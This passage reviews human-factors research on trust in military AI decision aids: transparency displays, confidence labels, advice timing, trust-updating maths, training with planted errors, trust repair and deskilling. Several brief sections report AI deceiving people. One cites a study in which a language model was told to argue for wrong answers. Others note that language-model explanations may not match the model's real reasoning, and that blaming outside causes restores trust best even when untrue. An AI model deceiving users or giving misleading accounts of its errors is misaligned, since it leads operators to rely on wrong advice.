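Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of robotic vehicles with help from software that recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

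*Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), the laboratory's summary of this and related experiments, reports that people became better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. People who took part in tests of a small robot built to accompany an infantry squad also found it more trustworthy, intelligent and human-like when it displayed more information. The laboratory lists this among the benefits, but displaying more information does not make a robot more reliable, so the extra trust may have been unearned. The U.S. Army later reported that its Next-Generation Combat Vehicle programme had adopted a transparent interface design from the laboratory.

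Later Australian experiments found much less improvement in rejecting bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, and the software's advice was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how heavily the software weighted speed, concealment and fuel. The fuller display added bar charts of each vehicle's scores, with symbols for conditions, such as rain, that the software had taken into account. If the software had overlooked the rain, the symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

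About half the students saw no information about the software's confidence. With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often (91% of the time instead of 85%) but rejected wrong advice barely more often (73% instead of 72%). They made nearly five more correct choices per 100 missions, almost all by accepting more correct advice. They also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

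In practice missions without advice, these students had chosen correctly 84% of the time. With advice and the basic display, they were right about 82% of the time but took two seconds less. The advice seems to have saved them time, but to have made them more accurate only when they could see the reasons for it.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments that used this task or a very similar one. With more transparency, people again accepted correct advice more often, rejected wrong advice about as often as before, and were more inclined to agree with advice in general. Neither of their two newest experiments, with 73 and 88 students, found a significant gain in overall accuracy on its own. The students may not have examined the extra information closely enough to find errors in it.

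A logistics officer choosing between vehicles benefits from accepting more good advice. That would not have helped the Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado, because they needed to reject a wrong classification. A programme that reports only overall accuracy could approve a display that leaves soldiers as likely as before to make the fatal error of accepting wrong advice.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also tried letting people open the fuller display when they wanted it, expecting them to read it more carefully if they had asked for it. In the second experiment, students opened it on 43% of missions. Of the 88 students, 21 never opened it and 12 always did. The students' choices were no more accurate than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, labelling a mission high-risk did not make students ask for more information, though the only risk to them was a smaller bonus.

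Instead, the software could choose what to show. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) proposes showing more of a machine's reasoning during planning and uncertain phases, and less in familiar tasks where people can infer its intentions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on autonomous ships, outlines a system that would estimate the operator's state and show reasons, uncertainty, alternatives or emergency instructions accordingly. This could give a busy soldier less to read. But if no warning appears, she can't tell whether the software found no problem or withheld a warning because it estimated that she was too busy.

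### Explanations in the Israeli targeting study

Most of this evidence comes from students, so the Israeli experiments are valuable because they tested explanations on military personnel. Shereshevsky reports that the gap between their approval of strikes recommended by humans and by AI closed when they received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice.

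The most specific description of what participants saw comes from a reader's comment under that post, which says that each proposed strike in the second experiment came with three points of source data. That would show an officer what information the system had used, but not necessarily how it had weighed the evidence. If only the second experiment included the data, other differences between the two experiments may also have helped close the gap.

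A higher approval rate does not show that the officers judged the strikes better. Suppose, with invented figures, that software proposes 100 strikes, of which 70 are sound and 30 mistaken:

| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Explanation that improves judgement | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 55 | 20 | 75 |

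Both explanations raise approval from 60 to 75, but the first prevents three mistaken strikes and the second adds ten. Researchers can tell them apart only if they know which strikes are mistaken, as the Australian researchers knew which vehicle was right. Approval can also rise for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The same reader notes that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

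A follow-up could give Israeli officers source data that contradicts some of the strike recommendations. If the extra information helps them judge, they should approve fewer of the contradicted strikes. If they approve more of those strikes as well as more of the sound ones, the information is mostly persuading them to approve.

### Confidence, evidence, reasons and alternatives

A confidence label takes almost no time to read. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of the students a label of "highly" or "somewhat" confident with each recommendation. They told the students that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, which was true. The labels changed what students did without improving their overall accuracy. On "highly confident" missions, students decided nearly two seconds faster but rejected wrong advice only 64% of the time, compared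 with 74% on "somewhat confident" missions.

This was reasonable, because students who accepted every highly confident recommendation would have been right 90% of the time, slightly more often than they were by checking. When mistakes only waste fuel, it makes sense to check these recommendations less carefully. The "highly confident" label becomes a problem if the rare mistake involves a friendly aircraft, because it discourages checking where the remaining errors are hardest to suspect.

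A low confidence rating can also mislead people. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on ice forming on aircraft, in which pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias. But many disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right. A confidence label also depends on how well the software can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. The Tornado's descent met the Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a label based on those criteria might well have reassured the operators that the classification was correct.

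Source data can reveal an error even when the software reports high confidence. An analyst who opens the original video may see that the "launcher" is a lorry with a crane. But checking takes time, and if she needs ten seconds for each of three items, she has used half of the minute that the Patriot crew had. The check also fails when the data contains the same fault that caused the software's error, or when the software selects only items that support its conclusion.

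A simpler approach is to mark the quality of each source. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which green, yellow and red showed how reliable each input was, based on factors such as the age of the information. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these colours than among people who had the same aid without them. The sergeant could read a red mark on the nine-hour-old bridge report in a second.

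The evidence does not clearly show that giving soldiers data without a recommendation is safer than giving them both. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared the two designs in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, using the same kind of vehicle task. People seemed to examine the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

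Soldiers may also ignore the advice on a display. In experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. That confidence might protect a soldier looking at a street from bad advice, but it would also lead her to ignore good advice. An analyst a thousand miles away does not have a direct view of the street to rely on.

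Reasons are most useful when the soldier knows something the machine does not, as the sergeant knew about the flood. A short list of reasons is quick to read, unlike the video, but Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not made up for the accuracy lost under severe time pressure. Reasons can also make a conclusion look as if someone has already checked it. A designer could make the reasons easier to check by starting with the assumption most likely to be false, such as "requires the bridge to be standing", instead of the plan's advantages.

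Showing alternatives reminds a commander that she has a choice, and comparing them can reveal which factors the software gives most weight to. If it ranks the northern track first for its cover, although the southern road is five minutes quicker, she can decide that speed matters more. Reading two plans takes longer than reading one, and people find it hard to compare options whose drawbacks vary sharply with small changes in conditions. Both options can also contain the same mistake, as they would if both routes crossed the missing bridge. In Talbert's example of a single highlighted building, highlighting a second building does not help much if the right decision is to wait. A targeting screen could always list "do not strike" and "get more information", with the expected drawbacks of each.

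### When the advice should appear

If an analyst sees the AI's yellow box before she has looked at the picture, she never finds out what she would have concluded without it. Designers can avoid this by delaying the box or by making her give her own answer first.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared fast and slow AI advice in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a study funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone and had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's assessment. In some blocks of trials the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

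When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with fast advice and 61.1% with slow advice. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who blindly followed wrong advice would have been wrong every time. People given fast advice resisted it about half the time when it was wrong, so "blind compliance", Baker and colleagues' term for this result, is inaccurate.

The slow advice was also more accurate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. People tend to check a more accurate system less, which should have made its errors harder to catch, so there is some reason to think the delay helped. But some participants may have answered before the colour appeared. Each person also saw only about 15 wrong recommendations from the slow AI, and the paper is inconsistent about whether workload stayed constant.

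If the advice was wrong at the stated rates, however, the human-AI teams had little or no overall advantage over the AI alone. People with fast advice were right about 79% of the time, compared with 78% for the AI. With slow advice they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. The delay seems to have made wrong advice less damaging, but participants would still have done better by always following the slow advice.

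Baker and colleagues also simulated groups by using a computer to combine the answers of people who had seen the same wrong advice. Groups of eight were right 74% of the time with fast advice and 100% with slow advice. The people in these groups never met or talked, but the difference suggests that a second or third operator is a less reliable safeguard when everyone sees the same instant recommendation, because they may all make the same mistake.

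Even a Patriot crew has time to wait a second, but a second is enough only for judgements people can make at a glance. An analyst studying a long video would need minutes. Delaying the colour also does nothing if she just waits for it to appear.

Requiring the soldier to make a judgement before she sees the machine's advice forces her to look for herself. In the aircraft test run by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and members of the public judged first in this way. That order may partly explain the low rates at which they followed wrong advice, and those rates might not hold for a system like Maven, which labels the picture first. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

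A person who has to judge every picture before seeing the AI's advice does the work that the software was meant to save her. She may also click on any answer just to unlock the advice, or defend her first answer because she has committed to it. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged hotel reviews on their own first, then mostly kept their answers even when the AI was right.

A unit could require soldiers to record their own judgement before seeing the software's in a random tenth of cases and for every strike near civilians. This would keep most of the time the software saves and give commanders the data to measure appropriate reliance. It could catch a launcher the software missed only if the sample included pictures in which the software had found nothing.

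### Explanations written by language models

The bar charts in the Australian task showed the numbers the software had used, so an omitted factor left a visible gap. When a language model explains why it chose the northern track, it generates more text, which may not match what led to the choice. The explanation may leave out the factor that mattered or mention a bridge inspection that never took place, but it still reads smoothly, so the soldier sees no gap like the one in the charts.

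Defense One reports that Americans are often willing to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, although they generally trust AI less than people in China do. Military chatbots carry the same danger. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites a 2024 report in The Intercept about a military chatbot built on Meta's technology. The headline called the chatbot's advertised advice on airstrikes "worthless". A weapons specialist may recognise such bad advice, but a junior staff officer who asked because she did not know the answer probably can't.

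Designers can make such text easier to check by printing the passage from the original report beside each factual statement, and by taking distances and fuel figures directly from a database. A statement with no source would then have a visible gap beside it, like the missing rain symbol. The officer still has to read the passages, because a model can cite a real document that does not support its sentence. The officer also could not tell from the passages whether the model had left out a report.

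Testers could give staff officers sound and unsound plans with equally fluent explanations, show the source passages in only some cases, and set a time limit taken from a real headquarters. The passages would be worth the screen space if seeing them led officers to reject more of the unsound plans without rejecting more of the sound ones.

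## Teaching soldiers how far to trust a system

A good display can show a soldier why software recommends one route over another, but she still needs to know how often its advice is right. She can learn that from an instructor, from test results or by using the system herself. Learning through use is slow when failures are rare, and on operations she may never find out whether the advice was right.

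### A simple rule for learning trust

Put trust on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.90 means the soldier expects the machine to be right nine times in ten. Count each correct recommendation as an outcome of 1 and each wrong one as 0. Psychologists often describe learning from outcomes with a rule of this form:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome - old trust)

The rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far trust moves towards the latest outcome. Suppose a soldier's trust is 0.90 and her rate is 0.2. One failure changes her trust by 0.2 × (0 - 0.90), or -0.18, which leaves it at 0.72. If the machine then works every time, her trust rises to 0.776, 0.821, 0.857, 0.885 and 0.908, so it takes five successes to get back above 0.90.

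If the machine had succeeded again, her trust would have risen by only 0.02. The rule uses the same rate for successes and failures, but the failure lowered her trust by nine times as much because she already expected the machine to succeed.

This makes a common finding harder to interpret. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people memorise pictures and then pick them out from pairs over 40 trials. An automated aid advised them and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. People rated their trust after every trial, and failures changed it more than successes did. Psychologists call this a negativity bias. But someone who follows the rule, and whose trust matches the aid's reliability, will also lose more trust after a failure than she gains after a success. She will lose 2.3 times as much if the aid is right 70% of the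 time, and nine times as much if it is right 90% of the time. People are overreacting to failure only if their losses exceed these ratios.

The best learning rate depends on whether the system is changing. At a rate of 0.2, a soldier's trust in a system that is right 90% of the time keeps fluctuating, typically about 0.10 above or below the true figure. A rate of 0.02 cuts this to about 0.03. But if the system gets worse, a soldier with the lower rate needs about 34 outcomes to close half the gap between her trust and the system's new reliability, compared with about three at the higher rate. A soldier should therefore start with a high rate, lower it as she gains experience and raise it again when the system changes.

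People can learn in roughly this way. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. A version of the updating rule with separate rates for the AI's right and wrong answers matched 75% of individual decisions. However, the task was unusually easy to learn, because an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time using the same confidence figures.

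### Where people depart from the rule

People can hold on to a first impression despite a lot of contrary evidence. In another of their conditions, Li and Steyvers made the AI more likely to be wrong when it reported high confidence. People began by expecting the AI to be right when it reported high confidence, and 44% never learned otherwise, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions.

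People often don't appear to change their estimate of an AI's reliability after seeing whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials the estimate did not change. Some of this is reasonable. If a person's estimate of 90% rests on ten earlier outcomes, one more success should raise it only to about 90.9%, which they might well round down. Estimates were more likely to change when the feedback was surprising. If a soldier's rating stays the same after a failure, an instructor can't tell whether the soldier learned nothing or rounded off a small change, so it is worth watching whether the soldier checks the next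 recommendation more closely.

Obvious errors probably lower trust in a machine more than subtle ones do. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a failure lowered trust slightly more when the person had already found the right answer alone, though the statistical evidence for this was marginal. An error that a soldier never notices can't lower her trust. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and she notices only two, she will think the system is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

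*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how people's estimates of a decision-support system's reliability vary with their exposure to the system and how noticeable its errors are. It distinguishes the sensitivity of these estimates from their calibration. For example, if three operators use systems that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and estimate 50%, 60% and 70%, their estimates are sensitive because they rise with reliability, but badly calibrated because each is 20 points too low. A course that only taught soldiers which of two systems was more reliable would not correct such underestimates.

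The result of a decision also affects trust, even when the machine performs the same. Yang and colleagues found that trust fell further after a machine failure if the person's final answer was also wrong. A soldier who catches a bad recommendation may therefore learn less from it than one who acts on it. A unit that reviews only its accidents will miss the machine failures that soldiers caught.

Laboratory studies have found that one unreliable aid can lower people's trust in reliable ones used alongside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors tested for this effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot monitored four drones at a time and chose one for a strike. One drone was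 faulty in four of the six scenarios, but the pilots did not trust the others significantly less.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The pilots also had orders to watch each drone for errors, which may have helped them judge each one separately. Separate judgments are right when the fault comes from something like a cracked lens, which doesn't affect the other drones. But if the cause is a flaw in software that all four share, the pilot should trust the other three less too. Training therefore needs to teach soldiers which parts, including software, their machines share.

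### How much a clean record can rule out

A system with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 - *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of making no errors in *n* independent trials. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with an error-free record. For long runs the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3.

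| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a Patriot crew had seen all nine missile engagements of 2003 go without error, it could not have ruled out an error rate of one in four. Under the updating rule, a soldier who began with trust of 0.50 and an updating rate of 0.2 would reach trust of 0.93 after those nine successes, far more than the evidence justified.

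If one failure occurs, a unit needs about 474 trials, instead of 300, to rule out an error rate above 1%. Three hundred frames from videos of the same ten lorries are closer to ten trials than to 300, because the software will probably treat each lorry the same way in every frame. And 300 daylight trials without a failure are no evidence of how the software performs at night.

Soldiers can better estimate how often a system fails if they pool their experience. A soldier who has seen 15 correct recommendations can rule out only error rates above 18%, but 20 soldiers who have seen 15 each can pool 300, if they used the same version in similar conditions and recorded every error they found. Few units will see that many recommendations in exercises, and they may not find out which were right. They need the developers' test data to estimate the error rate, and planned failures to learn what the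 system's mistakes look like.

A software update can make both the record and the soldiers' habits out of date. A hypothetical system classifies 1,000 pictures, 50 of them of tractors. The old version makes 50 errors, five of them on tractors. The new version makes 40 errors, 15 of them on tractors. Overall accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, so the developers announce an improvement. But accuracy on tractors has fallen from 90% to 70%, and soldiers who had learned to accept the system's classifications of tractors will now make more mistakes. Developers could catch this by running both versions on the same pictures and giving units a list of the pictures that only the new version gets wrong.

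### A training sequence

Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that US Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Training should aim for appropriate reliance rather than comfort, because people can be comfortable with a system that is about to fail.

Training can start with which targets the developers tested the system on, in what weather and against what attempts at deception, and how often it failed in each case. A single accuracy figure is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users to form accurate expectations as a possible remedy for automation bias, but the evidence it cites is mostly about the bias itself. In an experiment with 2,784 people who used AI to label data, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or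 if they already viewed AI favourably. So a briefing may not be enough when checking is tedious. A briefing can also mislead. The West Point cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues relied more on advisers described as well tested, even though those advisers were no more accurate.

Soldiers should then practise the same task with and without the machine. Practising without it shows each soldier how accurate they are on their own, which they need to know before they can judge whether to switch to the machine's answer. It also prepares the unit to carry on if the machine stops working, and may help preserve the underlying skill. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, compares this with practising map and compass navigation for when GPS fails. Hay wants units to train with AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong.

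Crews need to do this practice together, because automation can change how people talk to each other, and an instructor who trained each operator separately would not see that change. Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists that sometimes gave wrong cues. Those crews followed the wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they discussed less before deciding.

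The next step is to insert known errors. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. They planted two pump faults in the later trials. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Planted errors can correct excessive trust, but a general drop in trust does not help a soldier decide which recommendation to reject.

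To teach soldiers when to trust a system, the errors planted in training have to follow the pattern of its real ones. In Li and Steyvers's study, the AI's confidence was related to whether it was right. People shown ordinary confidence scores began by accepting 72% of the AI's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the end, they accepted 90% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones. If the errors had been random, people could have learned only how often the AI failed. An instructor whose system mistakes lorries with cranes for missile launchers should include those lorries in training, along with some real launchers, so that soldiers don't learn to reject every launcher the system reports.

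Planting errors also makes the system look worse than it is. If a system is normally wrong 5% of the time and the instructor replaces 20 of 100 recommendations with errors, about 24 will be wrong. A soldier who learns from that session alone will expect it to be right only 76% of the time. The instructor should explain afterwards that many errors were planted, give the normal error rate, and finish with a session at that rate.

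Some of the planted errors should imitate enemy tampering. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students discussed reasoning questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Students whose assistant had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row recognised that it was often wrong. But when asked why, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Soldiers who can't tell mistakes from deception need a procedure for reporting suspicious errors without having to guess the cause.

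Feedback seems to be the most important part of the sequence for a course to keep. When Jones and colleagues showed students the right answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants with a record of bad advice 21%. Without feedback, the good assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad ones 48%, so students had not learned to discount bad advisers. The assistants were always right or always wrong in the conversations that established their record, which should have made them easy to tell apart. A real system that is wrong one time in 20 would be much harder to judge without feedback.

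Even with feedback, the learning was fragile. In the first experiment, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded students in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth conversation, on a question the student had felt least sure about, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Instructors should therefore include cases that soldiers find difficult, because people who have learned to resist bad advice on easy questions may still accept it when they are unsure.

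Soldiers need feedback on the AI advice they reject as well as the advice they accept. On operations, a unit that strikes a target may later learn what it hit. If an analyst rejects a target the software suggested, usually nobody checks what was there. An analyst who trusts the software too much will eventually see some of its mistakes, but one who trusts it too little may reject correct advice for months without finding out. Training on recorded cases with known answers can correct both too much trust and too little.

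*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that conventional calibration training often needs 100 or more trials to estimate one person's error before feedback can begin. Calibration here means how well people's stated confidence matches their accuracy. At a minute per trial, 100 trials would take each soldier nearly two hours, and separate estimates for day, night and bad weather would take most of a working day.

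After an update, the unit should retest its soldiers as well as the software. Soldiers who have spent months learning how one version behaves may resemble the participants in the reversed-confidence experiment, many of whom could not give up an expectation that had become false. The comparison is loose, because the participants brought their expectation from outside the experiment and the AI did not change halfway through. A simple, direct test would be to train soldiers on one version, switch some of them to another without warning, and count how many recommendations it takes them to adjust.

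Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers who sat at a screen for less than an hour. Hay argues that the Army has to produce its own evidence by building AI into exercises at its combat training centres and comparing, for example, tired units with rested ones. A soldier who passes every step when rested may check the system much less on her third night without sleep.

### Questioning a recommendation before accepting it

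Soldiers can also learn to look for reasons why the machine might be wrong. A doctoral experiment on military cyber-intelligence tested three ways of getting people to do this: facing questions that challenge the AI's conclusion (adversarial questioning), thinking of alternative scenarios, and using an aid for reasoning about probabilities. The 156 participants worked with intercepted signals, imagery or public sources, and some of the material was more ambiguous than the rest.

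Adversarial questioning worked best, with people who used it scoring 13 percentage points higher on accuracy than the control group. The methods made more difference when the material was ambiguous. The published statistics fit a design with 12 groups of about 13 people, one for each combination of method and type of intelligence, in which everyone judged both clear and ambiguous material. That would mean comparing about 39 people who used adversarial questioning with about 39 in the control group, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 17 points, and even 9 would be worthwhile.

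Whether a unit would gain as much depends on how often its AI is wrong. Suppose that questioning leads people to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also five more of every 100 correct ones. If half the advice is wrong, people gain 15 correct answers per 100 cases and lose 2.5. The net gain of 12.5 is close to the improvement in the experiment. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, they gain 1.5 and lose 4.75, so questioning makes them less accurate. It could still be worthwhile if acting on wrong advice would kill civilians and rejecting correct advice would only cause a delay.

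Questioning also takes time that an air-defence crew does not have. It is better suited to reviewing intelligence reports and plans, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. For faster decisions, an instructor could use the questions after each practice engagement, so that crews learn the warning signs in advance. Researchers would need a separate experiment to find out whether people keep questioning the machine once nobody prompts them.

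### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust repair means trying to restore trust in a machine after it has failed. It is justified only if soldiers now trust the machine less than it deserves. A drone that has hit the wrong vehicle may deserve less trust than before, and in that case an apology that restored the old level of trust would put soldiers at risk.

Apologies and explanations have some effect on trust. The review of earlier research in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust, and that specific explanations work better than general ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025), however, cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and reports that such strategies failed to restore trust to its original level. For chatbots, *Who's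 Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. People's preferences among apologies are weak evidence of whether they would follow the chatbot's next piece of advice.

The explanation that best restores trust after a system fails may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors restored trust best and admitting a problem of integrity restored it least. A manufacturer would therefore have a motive to blame a software fault on dust on the lens. Soldiers who believed this would clean the lens and expect the problem to go away. Denial seems riskier for the manufacturer. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than making no attempt to repair trust, and apologies that accepted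 the blame did better than denials.

After a system makes a mistake, soldiers can check a correction they are shown, but they can only wait to see whether a promise holds. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used several messages for a robot that had made a mistake. One was an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. Another was an explanation that a smudge on the cameras had confused the system and that a staff member had cleaned the lens, which a soldier could inspect.

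Attempting a repair can also raise trust too far. An experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again* found that people trusted a robot more when it tried to correct its fault than when it did nothing, even if the correction was imperfect. A better way to show soldiers that a fault has been fixed would be to rerun the case that failed and then test many similar ones. If a drone mistook a crane lorry for a launcher, showing that it now recognises that lorry is weak evidence that it can recognise others. If it then identified thirty different crane lorries without an error, an error rate of 10% would still be possible, but soldiers would know how much had been tested.

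*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that as a robot's failures accumulate, verbal repairs such as apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore confidence in its ability and integrity. It also reports that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler repair that fails. This scepticism is probably useful, because repeated apologies for the same fault are good evidence that nobody has fixed it.

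Researchers know much less about how long a successful repair lasts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust on construction-style tasks after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. People aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. If the pattern holds in armies, where many junior soldiers are under 25, commanders cannot assume that trust will last because it recovers straight after an apology. However, the reflection period was much shorter than a deployment. To measure durability, researchers would have to test soldiers again after a week and after a month, checking whether they accept the repaired system's correct advice and still reject its mistakes.

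## Learning to decide, and keeping the skill, when a machine advises

A soldier may know exactly how often a system fails without knowing what it should have recommended. To correct it, she must be able to make the decision herself, and people learn to do that mostly through practice. If the software always proposes an answer first, a new lieutenant may never develop the judgement needed to check it, and an experienced captain may gradually lose that judgement.

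Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to an external aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or a language model. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Offloading does not always lead to deskilling that matters. For example, an officer who writes down a radio frequency instead of memorising it probably loses no skill she will need.

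### How people learn to judge a situation

In research for the US Army in the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions. The commanders said they simply followed procedures, the researchers recall in an account published by the USDA Forest Service. But in the stories they told, they usually recognised a typical situation and knew a typical response to it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that this happened in over 80% of cases, and that commanders showed signs of comparing options side by side in less than 12%.

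Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Here is how it would work for a sergeant leading a patrol into a village:

1. **She recognises the type of situation.** It looks like an ordinary market morning. She usually matches it to a general pattern, not to one remembered visit. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) compares this to using a toaster, which nobody does by recalling a particular slice of bread.
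2. **The pattern tells her what to do and what to expect.** She knows which signs to watch, what she can hope to achieve, what should happen next and what patrols normally do here.
3. **She checks her expectations.** The stalls should be open by now, but the street is empty. She stops, looks for more information and reconsiders what kind of situation this is.
4. **She imagines carrying out the usual action.** If it would work, she does it. If she foresees a problem, she changes the plan or thinks of another.

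The model describes how experienced people decide, but it does not show that they decide well. A commander can recognise a pattern that isn't there. The petty officer on the USS Vincennes, for example, was probably sure that he recognised an attack.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, was much more sceptical of intuition than Klein. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Nobody develops an intuition for roulette, for example, however long they play. Even in a predictable environment, people need prolonged practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be accurate, which is possible only if the task is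 predictable.

Kahneman and Klein counted warfare as predictable in their sense because good moves reliably improve the chances of success, even though the outcome stays uncertain. This seems right for some military tasks and doubtful for others. A lieutenant who misreads a map finds out within the hour, and the terrain stays the same. An officer who guesses what an enemy commander intends may wait weeks to learn whether she was right, and the enemy will try to be unpredictable. An officer may feel equally confident in both tasks, but her confidence deserves much more weight when she is reading the map.

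### What changes when software proposes first

Suppose two lieutenants, Adams and Brook, each plan 20 routes during a year of exercises. Adams takes ten minutes to ask the software for a route, read it and approve it. Brook first spends half an hour with the map, marking her own route and writing down when the platoon should arrive and where it is most likely to run into trouble. She then spends ten minutes comparing her plan with the software's.

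On one exercise the software sends both platoons along a valley floor. Brook had planned to avoid the valley because the map showed marsh. Her platoon finds the ground dry, because it is August and it hasn't rained for weeks. Brook learns to consider the season when she sees that symbol. Adams walks over the same dry ground, but it doesn't surprise her because, in Klein's terms, she had no expectation to check.

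Adams also learns less from her successes and failures. If her platoon arrives late, she can't easily tell whether she misread the ground or the software made an error. She may learn something about the software, but she made no prediction of her own to check against the delay. And she gets no practice at recalling how fast a loaded platoon climbs, because she never has to.

Brook's method also has a weakness, because a platoon can walk only one route. If it always takes the software's, Brook never learns whether hers would have worked, and she may start to judge her own routes by whether they match the software's. Her commander could have the platoon take her route on some exercises. Brook could also predict the arrival time for whichever route the platoon takes, so that she can check her prediction against the actual time on every exercise.

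Planning first takes longer. Brook spends 13 hours and 20 minutes on her 20 plans, while Adams spends three hours and 20 minutes. But Adams could use the ten hours she saves to plan 20 more routes by herself, at half an hour each, on problems the software generates. She would then have made as many attempts as Brook, and might have practised with floods, snow and blocked bridges that never occur in their training area. A simulator could show her the consequences within minutes. The harm comes from using the software in place of her own attempts, but software can also give her more attempts than an army could otherwise provide.

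The value of such practice depends on how accurate the material is. Stenson's *Army embraces AI to speed knowledge to force* describes an AI-written question for an Army doctrine test that relied on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the subject. A trainee would probably have learned the old rule. Generated scenarios could likewise teach a false pattern, for example if the enemy always attacked from the nearest wood.

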